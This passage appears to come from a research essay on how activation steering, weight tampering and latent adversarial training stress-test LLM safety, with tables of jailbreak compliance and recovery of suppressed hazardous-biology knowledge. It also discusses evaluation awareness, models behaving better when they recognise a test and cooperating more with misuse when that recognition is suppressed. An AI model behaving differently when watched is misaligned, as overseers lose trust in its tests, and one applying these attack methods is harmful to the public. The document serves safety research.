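| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained against activation changes | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the first six models, the steering result was a valid warning about ordinary users. Llama-3-8B refused almost everything when asked normally, so testing only that way would have missed a weakness that steering revealed. The text attack didn't need to reproduce the steered activations to succeed.

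The last row supports Mishra and colleagues, because steering broke a model that the text attack couldn't break. But 0% compliance under one text attack doesn't show that all other prompts would fail. The percentages are also rough, since Mishra and colleagues counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as compliant, even if it was harmless or made no sense.

### Tampering as a stress test

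Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, recommend testing a model by tampering with its internals, even when its users can only type prompts. Testing with prompts can only give a lower limit on how badly a model might behave, because nobody can try every prompt. There are more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues compare tampering to designing buildings for loads several times greater than expected.

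They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, of which five used prompts, two changed activations and four changed weights. The table shows the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology for the original model and for the best version from each of five methods. Guessing would score about 0.25.

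| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, nothing suppressed | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

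Representation Rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts, but tampering recovered nearly all of the suppressed knowledge. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, although the resulting model's text was often not fluent. Further training could undo the best suppression methods within 16 steps, and sometimes in one. One step is too little to reteach a model a subject, so much of the knowledge was presumably still in its weights.

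Che and colleagues use the prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Models that were more vulnerable to activation changes tended to be more vulnerable to the most successful prompt attack. The same was true of two mild weight changes, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and further training on harmless text. When they predicted how well the most successful prompt attack would work from the results of four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the quality of the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Tampering results didn't help predict how well the average prompt attack would work.

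Fine-tuning, or further training aimed at recovering the knowledge, also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a UK AI Security Institute attack that the defences' developers had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. The correlations were weaker, and only those for pruning and harmless training remained clear.

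These results conflict with the theorems less than they seem to, because the strongest results come from changing the weights. Changing the activations keeps the same policy but puts it in a state it may never reach, whereas changing the weights produces a different policy, whose activations can be reached by ordinary prompts. Mishra and colleagues' theorems concern only activation changes, so they neither support nor undermine the figures of 64 and 60. Fine-tuning tests whether the knowledge is still in the weights, and if it is, some prompt might bring it out. The evidence that activation changes predict unfamiliar prompt attacks is weaker, because the relationship was much less clear for the institute's attack.

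The results also don't establish an upper limit on what prompts can do. On the original model, the best prompt attack scored 0.75 and the best tampering attack scored 0.71. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning did better than the five prompt attacks on eight of them, but it generally didn't do better than Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation. Almost all of the 65 models are successive versions from eight training runs on one original model, so they are not independent tests.

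An upper limit would require a proof that covers every activation in a set containing all the reachable ones. Tampering attacks only search such a set, so they can miss violations, and the violations they find by changing activations may be ones that no prompt can cause.

### Training against activation changes

The model in the last row of the compliance table comes from latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues applied to Llama-3-8B in 2024. It is a version of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary changes the activations directly. In a simple form, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average over prompts x of

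max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} Loss(θ, x, δ)

Here δ is the change to the activations and ε is the largest size allowed for that change. The loss is high when the model misbehaves under δ.

The adversary isn't limited to reachable activations, so the method doesn't require knowing which ones are reachable. If a prompt nobody has thought of produces activations within ε of those seen in training, the model has effectively been trained to handle it. The compliance rates fit this idea. The ordinary Llama-3-8B had a compliance rate of 3.8% for normal requests and 92.8% under the text attack, and both fell to 0% with this method.

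However, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version to refuse harmful requests without changing its activations, and Mishra and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Some or all of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary refusal training. Che and colleagues included both versions in the nine models they tested and found that they could break every safety-tuned model, most easily by fine-tuning or with Cascade. The text attack's 0% result may not hold against a determined attacker who uses other prompts.

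The method also did little to help suppress biology knowledge. Adding it to RMU changed the increase under the best prompt attack from 0.08 to 0.07 and the increase under tampering from 0.31 to 0.32.

Choosing ε involves the same problem as the delivery robot's memory. A harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and a harmful one about killing a person might have activations a distance D apart in the layer that the adversary changes. If ε is at least D, the adversary can replace the harmful request's activations with the harmless one's. The later layers then receive the same numbers in both cases, so a model that always refuses the harmful request must also refuse the harmless one.

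Developers who want a useful model therefore have to keep ε small enough to preserve such differences, and some steering vectors will be larger than ε. This may explain why steering still worked in 91% of cases. That failure rate may be acceptable for a company that keeps its weights secret, but it is a real risk if the company publishes them, because anyone can then steer the model.

### Steering a model that may recognise a test

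Developers also use steering in their own safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so they try to suppress that recognition and see whether its behaviour changes.

The problem appears to be growing. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, an automated investigator examines Claude's internal activity and a judge scores the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested was linked to a specific choice or action in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

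*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes results from a steering test in that model's system card. Suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its test results suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when real users attempt misuse, and the steering removed a useful safeguard.

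The theorems suggest a third explanation, that the steering vector pushed the model into activations that no conversation produces, and this made its behaviour worse. Developers could check this by adding random vectors of the same length. If those increased misuse by a similar amount, the original increase would have little to do with evaluation awareness. Developers could also compare unsteered conversations that have similar content but differ in how strongly the model's activations indicate awareness of a test. Every activation in that comparison is reachable, although conversations that are otherwise alike can be hard to find.

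Anthropic has used unsteered transcripts in related work. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those with unusually strong internal signs of deception, evaluation awareness and similar concepts. In another analysis, steering changed the model's destructive behaviour, and the same pattern of activations appeared in unsteered transcripts. This makes it much less likely that the result depends on activations that never occur in use, though it doesn't show that the steered activations themselves are reachable.

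In the Mythos 5.2 system card, cheema finds little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore measures how often the awareness seems to affect a choice, but not whether the model would act worse without it.

Developers can also build steering into a product. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would steer the model, without telling the user, to keep it from helping develop frontier AI models. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched within 48 hours to visibly passing such requests to an older model, according to *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*. Under the original plan, a user could have triggered the steering by typing the right kind of request, so the product's reachable activations would have included steered ones that no prompt could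 produce in the model alone.
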